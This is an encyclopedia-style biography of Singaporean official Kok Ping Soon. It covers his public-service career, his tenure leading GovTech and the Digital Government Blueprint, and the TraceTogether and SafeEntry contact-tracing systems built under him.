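# Kok Ping Soon: career in Singapore's public service, at GovTech and at the Singapore Business Federation

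## Education and government posts before 2018

Kok Ping Soon, a Singaporean former civil servant, has been chief executive officer of the Singapore Business Federation (SBF) since June 2023. The SBF is the country's apex business chamber and represents companies in trade, investment and industrial relations. Before joining the SBF, he spent five years as Chief Executive of the Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds and runs digital systems for Singapore's government. He came to GovTech from the Ministry of Manpower, after earlier jobs in investment promotion, recruitment, tourism and national security.

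Only his later posts have firm dates:

- 2014 to 2018: Deputy Secretary (Development), Ministry of Manpower
- 1 May 2018 to 31 May 2023: Chief Executive, GovTech
- 1 April to 31 May 2023: CEO-designate of SBF, while still at GovTech
- From 1 June 2023: chief executive officer, SBF

Tan Hwee Hwee's magazine profile, *Interview with Kok Ping Soon*, gives the year 2014 but no month. Kok's start at GovTech is in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's announcement, *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints new Chief Executive* (2018). His last day at GovTech is in a 2023 biography from the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority, from when he joined its board. People Matters' *Singapore Business Federation appoints Kok Ping Soon as new CEO* includes the two months of overlap.

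Smart Nation's *Biography of Mr Kok Ping Soon*, from 2018, is the fullest official account of Kok's career before 2014, but it lists his employers in that period without years. So do the ACRA biography and ICC Academy's later *Kok Ping Soon*. The order of the early jobs comes mostly from Kok himself, who described them in July 2016 for *I Believe In Over-Communication*, Tan's profile of him in the civil service's magazine, Challenge.

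### Ministries, statutory boards and ranks

Singapore's ministries make policy, and statutory boards carry out much of it. They are public bodies that answer to a ministry, and each has its own founding law, governing board and chief executive. Ministries also influence who leads them. In December 2023, for example, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Leadership and Board Changes at the Singapore Tourism Board* (2023) named Olivier Lim, who also chaired the companies PropertyGuru and StarHub, as the tourism agency's new chairman. He succeeded Chaly Mah, who had served for seven years. A statutory board can therefore have a chairman from business and a career official as its chief executive.

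The most senior civil servant in a ministry is the Permanent Secretary. Deputy Secretaries are one rank below, and each is in charge of a group of policies or functions, indicated in brackets in their title, such as "Development". Senior directors come next. The Singapore Government Directory's *National Security Coordination Secretariat* shows the same order of ranks in that office, where Kok once worked as a senior director.

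Senior officials often move between ministries, and between ministries and statutory boards. Leo Yip started in the police, became Principal Private Secretary to Lee Kuan Yew in 2000, and went to the Ministry of Manpower as Deputy Secretary in 2002. A year later he was also running the Singapore Workforce Development Agency, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirement and Appointments* (2025). Teoh Zsin Woon was a Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Health from 2013, then at the Public Service Division from 2018. In 2021 she took up two Second Permanent Secretary posts concurrently, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2023).

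The government chose to publicise these careers, so they are not a random sample. But they suggest that Kok's path was fairly ordinary for a senior official in Singapore, including his move from a labour ministry to a technology agency. One difference from Yip and Teoh is that none of Kok's biographies lists a post as Permanent Secretary.

### GovTech before Kok

GovTech was nineteen months old when Kok took it over. The government formed it as a statutory board in October 2016, when it restructured the Info-communications Development Authority (IDA). In May 2017 came a second reorganisation. The government set up the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and placed GovTech under the Prime Minister's Office as the group's implementing agency. (Smart Nation is Singapore's national programme for using digital technology in government, the economy and daily life.)

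The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, also under the Prime Minister's Office, was the planning side of the group. It chose and ranked the main projects and drove digital transformation across government, while GovTech worked with individual public agencies to build the services. Ng Chee Khern linked the two as Permanent Secretary (Smart Nation and Digital Government) and chairman of GovTech, so the agency's chief executive reported to a board chaired by the top official for the policy.

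Kok's predecessor was Jacqueline Poh, who had been Managing Director of IDA from 2013 and then led GovTech from its first day. MDDI credits her tenure with the creation of Government Digital Services, a team that builds digital products for citizens, and lists the OneService app, the parking app Parking.sg and the National Trade Platform among that period's products. It also says she was instrumental in rebuilding the government's capabilities in data science, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. This work is part of her record rather than Kok's because it was all in place or under way before May 2018.

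### Education

Kok majored in economics at the National University of Singapore. His Smart Nation biography lists two later executive courses: the Advanced Management Programme at the International Institute for Management Development (IMD), a business school in Switzerland, and the Stanford Executive Programme at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The biography gives no year for the degree or either course.

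He also received a Lien Ying Chow Legacy Fellowship for a research project in China. The fellowship is an exchange programme between Singapore and China, in which fellows do research at leading universities and other institutions. Its organisers believe that China can learn from Singapore's public administration and corporate governance, and Singapore from China's "dynamism and entrepreneurial spirit". Applicants must be between 35 and 50 years old and have led at board or senior management level. Kok's biographies don't give the year of his fellowship or the subject of his research. He probably received it between about 2007 and 2018, since the programme marked its 15th anniversary in November 2022, according to the Lien Ying Chow Legacy Fellowship's *Double Celebration for the Nanyang Centre for Public Administration* (2022), and his 2018 biography already includes the award.

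### From a bank to the Economic Development Board

Kok's first job was at Standard Chartered Bank, persuading large corporate clients to borrow. The official biographies omit this job, and Global Government Forum's 2023 profile *Smart fellows* describes him as having spent his whole career in government, but Kok's own account is better evidence. He told Challenge in 2016 that he had come to feel there should be "more to work than making money", considered what he was good at (he understood companies and liked marketing), and applied to the Economic Development Board (EDB).

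The Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB), the statutory board that brings foreign investment to Singapore, describes itself as the lead agency for strategies "to enhance Singapore's position as a global business centre". Its officers, many of them posted abroad, try to win over companies one at a time. Kok was doing this work at 25, and he remembered EDB as Singapore's "best business school" because young officers there could pitch the country to the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. The biographies do not list his title or any particular investment under his name.

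He then joined Contact Singapore, a government initiative with offices abroad that sought to attract people to Singapore rather than companies. In a 1997 Singapore Government speech, the speaker described the London office as an information and resource centre for foreign professionals and overseas Singaporeans looking for careers or education in Singapore. The other five centres were in Sydney, Perth, Boston, Los Angeles and Vancouver. In a speech at the Los Angeles launch, which is kept by the National Archives of Singapore, the speaker explained that professionals now moved from country to country and that Singapore wanted to attract some of them.

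Kok worked in the Boston office. The Harvard Crimson (1997) reported on how that office approached students. The government put resources into the scheme, but private companies did the hiring. The demand at the time was for people in information technology, finance, media, telecommunications, health care and engineering. American companies including General Motors and IBM had shown interest in taking part. Andrew Fung was the centre's director in October 1997. Kok has described his job there only as attracting talent to Singapore, and it is not clear when he arrived.

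He spent six years in the United States working for EDB and Contact Singapore, in San Francisco and in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Smart Nation does not specify which job was in which city, but he probably worked for EDB in San Francisco, where it has an office, and for Contact Singapore in Cambridge, across the river from its centre in Boston. How he split the six years between them is unknown.

### Tourism, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry

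Back in Singapore, Kok joined the Singapore Tourism Board, the statutory board that develops and promotes the country as a destination, to draw up an industry plan called Tourism 2015. "So I went from hustling investors to hustling talent to hustling tourists," he joked to Challenge. Global Government Forum says these three pursuits took up his first decade of work. No more precise duration is available for this period.

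After the Tourism Board, Kok moved to its parent ministry, the Ministry of Trade and Industry. He told Challenge that his work in both places included assessing tourism products, with visits to theme parks and expensive restaurants. This fits the ministry's remit, as its Industry Division has handled policy for manufacturing, services and tourism, as well as climate change and sustainability, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) biography *Pee Beng Kong*. Like Kok, Pee moved between the ministry and its agencies, leading the division between two senior posts at EDB. There is no record of Kok's title at the ministry or of whether he worked in the same division.

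Kok may have worked at the Ministry of Manpower before 2014. The Smart Nation biography lists the ministry among the places where he held "various positions" before that year, separately from his job there as Deputy Secretary, which would make 2014 a return. But Kok did not mention an earlier spell in the 2016 profile, and Tan writes of him "joining" the ministry in 2014. The biography lists Manpower between Trade and Industry and the Tourism Board, but nothing indicates that the list is chronological.

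### National security

Immediately before he became a Deputy Secretary, Kok was Senior Director of the National Security Co-ordination Centre. The centre was part of the National Security Co-ordination Secretariat, a unit of the Prime Minister's Office that describes itself as responsible for national security planning and coordination. The centre's role was to get ministries and agencies to work together, and it led or supported programmes across government for security, resilience and preparedness against strategic threats.

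This was his first known post at the centre of government, and the first whose purpose was to coordinate other agencies instead of promoting Singapore to outsiders. It is also the least documented of his senior jobs. The official description covers only the centre's function and includes no programme attributable to Kok, and he did not discuss the job in the 2016 profile.

### Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Manpower

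The Ministry of Manpower, Singapore's labour ministry, was called the Ministry of Labour until 1998. According to the National Archives of Singapore's *Singapore. Ministry of Manpower*, the government changed the name because the ministry would develop a workforce that could compete globally, as well as look after workplaces.

As Deputy Secretary (Development), Kok oversaw national policy on workplace safety and health, human capital development (the skills of the workforce and how employers manage people), and SGSecure for Workplaces, the part of Singapore's counter-terrorism preparedness campaign that deals with employers and their staff. He also oversaw the ministry's Corporate Support Group, which worked on service quality, digitalisation, staff engagement and training for future needs. These were his responsibilities as of 2018, and the biography does not show whether they were the same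 when he started.

Soon after he arrived in 2014, Kok joined inspections of chemical plants, shipyards and foreign workers' dormitories incognito. Tan reports that Kok saw construction sites with shaky scaffolding and dormitories that looked like military barracks. He wrote about the visits on his ministry intranet blog so that staff in other departments would know what the inspectors did.

According to the 2016 profile, Kok held lunchtime meetings called "MOM Bites" to explain policies to staff, and informal sessions that brought together people from different departments. By July 2016 he had met almost 500 of the ministry's 1,700 officers in the informal sessions. He passed on what senior management was discussing, collected complaints and suggestions about the organisation, and used the blog to answer questions left over from staff meetings. He argued for what he called "over-communication",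 because he thought people in a large organisation work towards the same goals only if they hear its mission, vision and values repeatedly.

His most concrete work at the ministry was a set of service principles that he developed with a team of officers, known by the acronym HEART: hear people out, make it easy, anticipate their needs, respect every individual, be timely. Some enforcement officers objected that their job was to catch people who broke the law, and they did not see why they had to be nice to them. Kok replied that the principles could apply to offenders too. Officers could simplify the procedure after a detention ("make it easy") and treat the person with dignity ("respect"). His answer is reasonable, but it deals with how officers treat people after catching them and doesn't explain what "anticipate their needs" would mean on an inspection.

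The profile is good evidence of what Kok did and how he explained it, but weak evidence of whether any of this improved the ministry's service. It appeared in a magazine that the Prime Minister's Office publishes, relies on Kok's own account, and contains no before-and-after figures on complaints, waiting times or staff opinion.

When Kok considered an officer for a higher post, he wanted to look at "learning agility" as well as ability, achievements and ambition. He said a newcomer may well be "blur like sotong" (Singlish for clueless; *sotong* means squid) but should pick up the necessary skills over time. He kept a journal to review what he had done right or wrong in one job before moving to the next.

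Kok's degree was in economics, and none of his listed employers before GovTech was a technology agency. The closest link to technology in the official record is the digitalisation work in the Corporate Support Group, though that work is not in the 2016 profile. He came to GovTech as a generalist with long experience in marketing and a more recent interest in how large organisations treat their staff.

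### Board and council seats in 2018

Smart Nation lists four outside roles that Kok held at the time of his move. Two were close to his work on human capital. He sat on the boards of the Human Capital Leadership Institute and the Institute for Human Resource Professionals (IHRP). According to IHRP, the Ministry of Manpower set it up together with the National Trades Union Congress and the Singapore National Employers Federation. Kok was already on its board five years before he went to work for a business chamber.

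In his third role, he was a District Councillor in the North West Community Development Council, one of the district bodies that run community and assistance programmes in Singapore. In his fourth, he was a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Futures Council on Behavioural Sciences. The biography has no starting dates for any of the four roles.

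## Chief Executive of GovTech, 2018 to 2023

Kok took over GovTech from Jacqueline Poh on 1 May 2018, after the government announced the change on 9 April. According to MDDI, the agency's chairman, Ng Chee Khern, thanked Poh for an organisation that was "bold and prepared to take risks". Explaining the choice of Kok, Ng called him "a person who cares for people" and expected him to develop GovTech's people and culture, "further strengthening and embedding the changes that Jacqueline initiated". Ng did not mention any technical skill. The board seems to have wanted a manager who would consolidate what Poh had started, which fits Kok's record at the Ministry of Manpower.

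### The Digital Government Blueprint

On 5 June 2018, five weeks into Kok's term, Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean launched the Digital Government Blueprint, a five-year plan with targets for digital public services. MDDI's *Launch of Digital Government Blueprint* (2018) attributes the plan to the whole Smart Nation and Digital Government Group, and Kok would have had little time to shape it. His job was to carry it out, and when he left, GovTech (2023) said he had "spearheaded the implementation".

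The plan's slogan was a government that is "digital to the core, and serves with heart". This meant redesigning work around data and computing, and automating routine tasks so that officials could give more personal help. Smart Nation Singapore's *Digital Government Blueprint (Summary)* (2018) has fourteen targets for 2023. A revised version, MDDI's *Digital Government Blueprint* (2020), added a fifteenth target of moving 70% of eligible systems to the commercial cloud (computing capacity rented from private companies). It also changed the time limit for sharing data between agencies from under ten days to seven working days, which is hardly stricter because seven working days span at least nine calendar days.

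In a 2023 presentation, GovTech (2023) reported results for seven of the fifteen targets:

| Target for 2023 | Result GovTech reported in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 75–80% of citizens "very satisfied" with digital services | 85% gave a rating of 5 or above |
| 75–80% of businesses "very satisfied" | 76% gave a rating of 5 or above |
| 90–95% of transactions completed digitally from end to end | 94% of services could be completed this way |
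| All services offer e-payment | 96% |
| 20,000 public officers trained in data analytics and data science | 20,000 |
| Every ministry family has at least one AI project | All 20 ministries had submitted plans to use AI |
| 70% of eligible systems on the commercial cloud | Over 60% |

The e-payment figure was just below its target, and the cloud figure was further below. The satisfaction results are harder to judge because the targets were for people who were "very satisfied", while the results included everyone who gave a rating of "5 & above". GovTech did not state the highest possible rating. If it was 6 or 7, some of those people may have been only fairly satisfied.

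The government also interpreted its AI target generously. The Blueprint asked for an AI project in every ministry family (a ministry and its agencies), as a measure of how many used AI to deliver services or make policy. Smart Nation Singapore's *Digital Government* counts the target as met because every ministry had submitted a plan, but it is unclear how many had a working project by the end of 2023. GovTech's presentation also gave no results for pre-filling every service with data the government already holds, or for giving all public officers basic digital literacy.

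### Moments of Life

Kok explained what he wanted from the Blueprint at a media conference at Singapore Management University in late June 2018. "It's not about taking existing forms and putting them onto the web," he said, according to GovTech's *Doing things differently, not just digitally* (2018). In his account, government had developed digital services in sequence, starting with policy makers, then operations staff who wrote the specifications, and finally a supplier who built the system. Singapore's 16 ministries and 84 agencies had structures to match, but citizens' needs involved more than one agency. A new mother had to go to the Immigration and Checkpoints Authority to register the birth, to the Ministry of Social and Family Development for the Baby Bonus (a cash gift and a savings account for the child), and to the Health Promotion Board for immunisation records.

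The Moments of Life (Families) app combined the three. Parents logged in with Singpass, the national digital identity, and the app filled in most of their details. Registering the birth then triggered the Baby Bonus application, according to GovTech's *Five key features of the new Moments of Life (Families) app*. Parents could also look up vaccinations, search for preschools by location, and see their fees and vacancies.

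The first version of the app offered online registration only to parents whose child was born in one of three public hospitals and who had registered their marriage in Singapore. It removed repeated form-filling, but parents still had to collect the birth certificate in person. Until they did, the registration was incomplete and the government would not process the Baby Bonus, according to the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's factsheet *Moments of Life Initiative Begins with Supporting Every Young Child*.

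The app improved over Kok's term. By August 2020, when it became LifeSG and took on more than 40 services, parents were using it to register seven in ten newborns. Smart Nation Singapore (2020) reported that registering a birth and applying for the Baby Bonus took 15 minutes, down from 60. According to LifeSG, digital birth certificates followed on 29 May 2022, almost four years after the app's launch. Parents had previously had to make a trip for the paper certificate, so this change probably came closest to what Kok had described in 2018.

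He did not originate the app, which launched on 29 June 2018 after twelve months of surveys, interviews and prototypes. That work began about ten months before he arrived, and the app's feedback address belonged to the Public Service Division. The GoBusiness portal, which opened in October 2019, belongs more clearly to his term. Someone opening a food business previously had to fill in up to 14 forms with 845 fields. The government replaced them with a single form of no more than 90 fields and, where possible, sent it to the relevant agencies at the same time, which cut 10 to 14 days from the process.

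### The shared systems

Services like these are slow and expensive to build if every agency starts from nothing. In February 2019 Kok told an industry audience that digitalisation meant rebuilding the systems behind a form until the government no longer needed the form, rather than turning it into a PDF, according to GovTech's *How the government is building citizen centric digital services*. GovTech's farewell statement credits him with overseeing three shared systems.

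The Singapore Government Tech Stack is a collection of ready-made software components and infrastructure that agencies can use to build their services. An early user was MyInfo, which passes on a person's details from government records with that person's consent. Its developers built the pilot in four months instead of the year such a project would typically take. Uptake across government was slower. In *Opening Remarks*, Kok's successor, Goh Wei Boon, put the stack's share of planned new application projects, by value, at 19% in the 2022 financial year, 32% in 2023, when Kok left, and 54% in 2024.

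The Government Commercial Cloud lets agencies run their less sensitive systems on the machines of companies such as Amazon Web Services instead of on government premises. The government announced this "Cloud First" policy in October 2018. According to Goh's figures, agencies had moved 38% of eligible systems by March 2021, 66% by March 2023 and 79% by December 2023. The government therefore passed its 70% target after Kok's departure, though most of the migration happened under him. At his last industry briefing, in May 2023, Kok said that moving to the cloud had saved 30 to 40% per system on average and made development 3 to 14 times faster (Hirdaramani, 2023, *Singapore’s digital government to prioritise industry collaborations, sustainable procurement*). These are GovTech's own estimates, and the wide range for development speed probably covers very different kinds of project.

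The Government Cyber Security Operations Centre watches government systems for attacks. GovTech commissioned it in 2022 to replace a monitoring centre from 2007. MDDI's *GCSOC (Factsheet)* (2023) describes a staff of 60 who combine threat data from many sources, search for intruders that existing defences may have missed, and help agencies investigate incidents. One of the centre's tools scans the internet every day for fake copies of government websites.

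### When to mandate a common tool

Kok was wary of forcing agencies to use what GovTech built. "Be careful what you mandate!" he told Global Government Forum in 2023. He thought agencies should define their own problems and the outcomes they wanted, and keep some room to try new applications and programming languages. GovTech's tools therefore had to be "better, faster, cheaper" than what an agency already had. He also had a commercial reason for this view, because GovTech earned most of its income by charging ministries and agencies for staff, devices, services and infrastructure.

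He preferred incentives. Each ministry had a chief digital strategy officer and a digitalisation plan, and ambitious plans could win central funding. If an agency wanted to build a tool that others might need, GovTech could pay for its development and add it to the Tech Stack. Agencies also scored their own progress on a "digital maturity index".

Kok treated Singpass as an exception. The government launched it in 2003 and soon afterwards stopped agencies from running their own login systems. Kok argued that everything that came later, including facial recognition and MyInfo, depended on that decision, because improvements to one system reached every service at once. GovTech also invited banks and other companies to accept Singpass, which gave people more reasons to use it. By 2023, 97% of residents over 15 had Singpass, and the app had 4.1 million users.

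The argument is convincing for a login, because each additional service makes a shared one more useful and agencies lose little by dropping their own. It is weaker for specialised software, where agencies' needs differ, though Kok thought agencies overstated the differences. "We need to break the mindset that the government is very unique," he said at the 2023 briefing, where he presented a S$0.6 billion tender for ready-made subscription software. The Singpass mandate he was defending was already fifteen years old when he joined GovTech.

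Kok next wanted Singpass to work with other countries' digital identities, and imagined them becoming "like the next generation of passports". He thought the technology was easy and saw the European Union's framework as a model. Progress had been slower than he hoped, and he thought it needed more political will.

### Hiring and training

GovTech had about 3,500 staff by 2023 and competed for them with technology companies that were opening development laboratories in Singapore. In July 2020 it was trying to fill more than 400 vacancies, according to GovTech's *More users pleased with user friendly government digital services, says poll* (2020). Kok sought to pay close to private-sector rates without leading the market, and to attract staff with a sense of purpose, autonomy and the chance to master a skill. He argued that an engineer at a global company might work on a tiny part of an enormous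 problem, while at GovTech the same person could "solve a data science problem for a whole ministry".

The Smart Nation Fellows programme brought in experienced technologists from the private sector and paired them with "bureaucracy hackers", officials who helped them get through government procedures. Kok wanted Fellows to define their own jobs rather than fill existing ones. "I want to let them draw the box," he said. When one Fellow wanted to operate an autonomous robot beyond the operator's line of sight, Kok let him hire a team.

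GovTech applied this work during the COVID-19 pandemic. It adapted SPOT, a four-legged robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, to patrol Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park. The robot played a recorded message asking visitors to keep their distance and used cameras to estimate how many people were there. SPOT also carried medicine to patients at an isolation facility in the Changi Exhibition Centre. The robots reduced contact between people and saved some staff time, but there are no figures for how much.

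That Fellow later returned to the private sector. Kok did not mind, since GovTech kept the intellectual property and former Fellows continued to advise its staff. Other Fellows stayed. GovTech reports that Wang Zhen, who had worked at Google, became a Distinguished Engineer after six months. Kok ran and defended the fellowship, which GovTech says began in 2016, before he became chief executive.

Kok himself set up the Digital Academy to teach digital skills across the public sector, and the 2020 Blueprint gave early 2021 as its planned opening date. Officials without a technical background could also take a course in product development and then work with engineers on a real project. Permanent Secretaries had their own training, including a course developed with Harvard's Kennedy School. Kok wanted them to "know enough to be dangerous", so that they could ask the right questions, but he did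 not need them to program. When Global Government Forum asked whether Singapore now had leaders who understood digital technology, he answered, "Not yet. Trying!"

### Paying for projects

Government purchasing usually requires a buyer to specify a product before paying for it. This is awkward for software, because developers often find out what users need only by building something and testing it. Kok described three ways around the problem:

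- **Small experiments.** GovTech staff could spend up to S$250,000 over six months on experimental development without normal procurement.
- **Promising results.** If an experiment worked, its managers could buy tools or services worth up to S$2 million from pre-approved suppliers without a full tender.
- **Large projects.** GovTech and the Ministry of Finance agreed to release money in stages. Finance managers approved the general idea, then funded one "sprint" (a short round of development) at a time.

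Before each sprint, project managers had to show that the problem was worth solving and that their method, measures of success and cost estimates were sound. The finance managers did not examine detailed specifications because, as Kok put it, "we've not decided yet what to build".

The logic is good, because a bad idea can fail after one cheap sprint instead of after a long contract. But the method relies less on a written specification and more on the judgement of the people who approve each payment, which was a known weakness. In October 2020 the Ministry of Finance's *AGO Report* (2020) acknowledged recurring lapses in complex purchases such as IT, and said that the experience needed to handle them would take long-term effort to build. Kok gave no figures on how many experiments GovTech funded or how many failed.

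GovTech also opened more work to outside companies. Under its co-development model, government engineers built one part of a system and a company built another. These projects grew from about 11% of technology procurement in the 2020 financial year to a projected 45% in 2023.

### Satisfaction, spending and audits

Joseph Leong, who had succeeded Ng as chairman, thanked Kok in 2023 for "steady and capable leadership" and for an organisation with "people centricity and service at its core". According to the farewell statement, citizens and businesses had also become more satisfied with digital services.

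The surveys support this, but citizens' satisfaction peaked in 2019, Kok's second year, before the pandemic and before most agencies had moved to the cloud. GovTech's *More Citizens and Businesses Satisfied with Government Digital Services* (2019) gives scores for 2018 of 78% among citizens and 69% among businesses, each up five points. In 2019 they rose to 86% and 77%. By 2023 the citizens' score had slipped to 83% and the businesses' score had risen to match it. The 2019 survey had a decent sample of about 1,500 citizens and 1,500 businesses, but GovTech and its sister office ran it themselves.

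The spending figures are projections for the whole government. The government expected to spend S$3.5 billion on technology in the 2020 financial year and S$3.8 billion in each of the next two, according to GovTech's *Government’s FY22 ICT spending to hold steady, close to $4 billion* (2022). For 2023 the projection fell by 13% to S$3.3 billion. GovTech's *Government projected to spend more than $3 billion on ICT in FY23* (2023) attributes savings to bulk purchasing and the cloud. That may be right, but the totals alone don't show whether the government expected to pay less for its systems or to buy fewer of them.

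The independent Auditor-General's Office was more critical. Its report for the 2019/20 financial year found weak checks on "privileged" users, who have the most powerful access to a system, and poor control over who held accounts. The office had raised both problems in earlier reports. In its reply to Parliament, the Ministry of Finance said that the government had more than 2,000 systems, built by different suppliers since the 1980s. When an officer changed jobs, someone had to update that officer's access to each of them by hand.

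The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group was automating this work, with deadlines from December 2022 to December 2024. Some early evidence suggested that this helped, as auditors examined five of the 38 agencies using the new account system and found no lapses of that kind. But in a later parliamentary question, recorded in the Ministry of Finance's *Continued Scrutiny by AGO on AGD's IT Security Controls*, Gerald Giam said that auditors had for three years flagged weak controls over the most privileged account at the Accountant-General's Department.

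Kok does not deserve all the blame for this, because the systems predated his appointment by decades and each agency was responsible for its own. Still, GovTech regulated data protection and security across the public sector, so the audits are as relevant to his record as the satisfaction surveys.

### The handover to Goh Wei Boon

GovTech announced on 30 March 2023 that Goh Wei Boon would replace Kok on 1 June, the day Kok moved to the SBF. Goh had spent 27 years in the public service and was Chief Executive of the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, a government agency that develops technology for cyber defence and counter-terrorism. Unlike Kok, who was a generalist, Goh had held technology development posts for much of his career.

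Goh still holds the post, according to GovTech's *Our team* (updated 19 October 2026). He inherited several of the problems Kok had worked on and named ageing systems, duplicated effort and rising costs among the main challenges. Lim (2026) reported in *GovTech addresses staff questions, concerns in “Ask Me Anything” session* that GovTech laid off 93 staff in July 2026 in a phased restructuring.

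## TraceTogether and SafeEntry during the COVID-19 pandemic

GovTech built Singapore's two main contact-tracing systems in the first half of 2020. TraceTogether recorded which people had been near each other, and SafeEntry recorded which places they had visited. When Kok left GovTech in 2023, the agency said he had "led the development" of both. But documents from the time contain far more about his staff than about him. Ministers handled the later dispute over police access to the data, and Kok has no documented part in it.

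### Who built the systems

Jason Bay, the senior director who ran GovTech's Government Digital Services team, came up with the idea for TraceTogether. According to GovTech's *Annual Report 2020/2021* (2021), Bay heard about Singapore's first COVID-19 case on the radio and pitched a mobile app to colleagues at the Ministry of Health. Weiss and Mehta, who wrote a case study of the project, say the app took eight weeks to develop. The annual report names Bay, Dominic Chan and Quek Yang Boon as the team leads, and a software engineer, Alex Ng, as technical lead for SafeEntry's business portal and app. The report mentions Kok only in its lists of directors, senior managers and committee members.

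According to Singapore Management University (2022), Kok's deputy, Chan Cheow Hoe, attributed the app's fast development to cloud infrastructure, the Singapore Government Tech Stack, and a "bimodal" organisation, in which some teams keep established systems stable while others develop new products quickly. Kok oversaw the cloud infrastructure and the Tech Stack, so he probably contributed more through them than through the app's design.

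In an article from around the middle of 2020, Kok wrote that years of investment in fibre networks, technology companies and government engineers had "started to bear fruit". He presented TraceTogether and SafeEntry as additions to the largely manual tracing that Singapore had used against SARS in 2003, and said that more than two million people were using SafeEntry every day. He made a similar case for early investment in a second article, *The GovTech strategy behind Singapore's Covid response*.

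The first article also describes GovTech's May 2020 "Idea Sprint", in which more than 300 participants submitted over 70 proposals, including wearable devices for contact tracing and personal risk scores based on whom someone had been near. Kok did not discuss privacy, although such scores raise obvious questions about it. In his 2023 farewell interview with Global Government Forum, his only example from the pandemic was the robot dogs, and he did not mention TraceTogether.

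### How TraceTogether worked

TraceTogether used BlueTrace, a set of communication rules that Bay's team designed. As UNDP's *BlueTrace* explains, it combined decentralised and centralised tracing. Phones recorded encounters between themselves, and the health authorities used those records when someone fell ill. The process had six steps:

1. A user registered a phone number, and the app obtained temporary identifiers to broadcast in its place.
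2. When two devices were near each other, they exchanged these identifiers over Bluetooth. The identifiers changed frequently so that a stranger could not use them to follow a phone, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *OpenTrace*.
3. Each phone saved a record of the encounter. Deloitte, which examined the published code, found that the record included the other device's temporary identifier, both phone models and the strength of the signal. Signal strength gives a rough idea of distance.
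4. The record stayed on the phone in encrypted form, and the app deleted it after 25 days, as Vivian Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, told Parliament. He was the minister in charge of Smart Nation.
5. If the user tested positive, the government sent a PIN. The phone uploaded its records only after the user had entered the PIN, according to the news site Mothership (2021).
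6. The Ministry of Health matched the identifiers to phone numbers and contacted the people who had been close by.

Some people had no smartphone, and the app had a weakness on iPhones that its designers could not reliably fix, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*. The government therefore added the TraceTogether Token, a small device that exchanged the same Bluetooth signals as the app. The token had no GPS or internet connection, so contact tracers could read its data only after an infected user handed it over, according to MDDI's *Factsheet*.

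The token worried people more than the app had. Rice Media's *Are Our Fears About The TraceTogether Token Justified?* reports that a petition against the token gathered over 42,000 signatures. According to GovTech's *Improving TraceTogether through community engagement*, GovTech let four outside experts take a token apart, and after an hour they agreed that it would do only what the government said it would.

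This was good evidence that the token did not secretly track its owner's location, but it did not show what the authorities might do with the data once they had it. Deloitte pointed out that government agencies could link a phone number to a person, so users would have to rely on the law for protection against their own government. *Legal preparedness in implementing digital contact tracing apps*, by the legal scholar Hui Yun Chan (2026), cites a 2020 study by Leith and Farrell on the app's technical limits. They found that the government and Google jointly managed user data, including phone numbers, and that Google could potentially track users' locations.

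### How SafeEntry worked

SafeEntry was a digital check-in system that recorded who visited a place and when they arrived and left, so that health officials could find others who had been there at the same time as an infected person. GovTech built it from two products it already had, according to OpenGov Asia (2024). A travel and health declaration system provided the check-in page, and a portal for users of the national digital identity let businesses register and get their own QR codes.

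The first version of SafeEntry scanned the barcode on visitors' identity cards. Ng's team installed it at four food markets in two and a half days, after the government limited entry to them on 24 April 2020 (date from Wikipedia's *SafeEntry*). theAsianparent reported that workplaces, schools and other busy premises had to use the system from 12 May. Visitors could later check in by scanning a venue's QR code with the TraceTogether app, showing a token for staff to scan, or tapping their phone or token on a Bluetooth device at the door, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Digital Contact Tracing*. Smart Nation Singapore reported in *Responding to COVID-19 with Tech* that by 2021 people were checking in more than 10 million times a day at 200,000 locations.

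Balakrishnan assured Parliament that neither the TraceTogether app nor the token tracked a user's location. That was a fair description of the Bluetooth records, but SafeEntry was designed to record the places people visited. Once people used the same app or token for both systems, the government could learn where they had been as well as whom they had met.

### From voluntary to compulsory

The app launched on 20 March 2020, and Singapore became the first country to use a digital contact-tracing tool nationwide. About 1.5 million people had downloaded it by late May, when Balakrishnan said it would stay voluntary for "as long as possible", according to The Star's *Singapore contract trace app is opt-in ‘as long as possible’* (2020). In June he said take-up of around 25% was too low, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2020) reported. Nationwide distribution of tokens began on 14 September,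 according to Singapore Management University.

Chan dates the decision to make TraceTogether compulsory to October 2020. In practice, people needed the app or a token to enter places where SafeEntry was mandatory. *Advisories on Collection of Personal Data for COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2021), from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, lists the exceptions businesses could make by May 2021, such as for short-term visitors who could not register and people whose phone batteries had died.

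In November 2020, the government's pandemic task force said that at least 70% of the population had to join TraceTogether before Singapore could enter the next phase of reopening, as the opposition leader Pritam Singh (2021) recalled in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*. Take-up then rose quickly and was above 80% by 1 February 2021, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021).

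| Date | Stage | Take-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Government announces the token | About 25% | Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy |
| Early December 2020 | Token distribution under way | About 50% | Singh |
| 21 December 2020 | Threshold for reopening reached | 70% | Singh |
| 5 January 2021 | Day after the disclosure about police access | 78% | Balakrishnan |
| 1 February 2021 | Bill on police access introduced | Over 80% | MDDI |
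| End of July 2021 | TraceTogether needed for check-ins | 99% | GovTech |

These figures include everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, whether or not they used it. Singh told Parliament that some users reportedly opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth, which stopped the app from recording anyone nearby.

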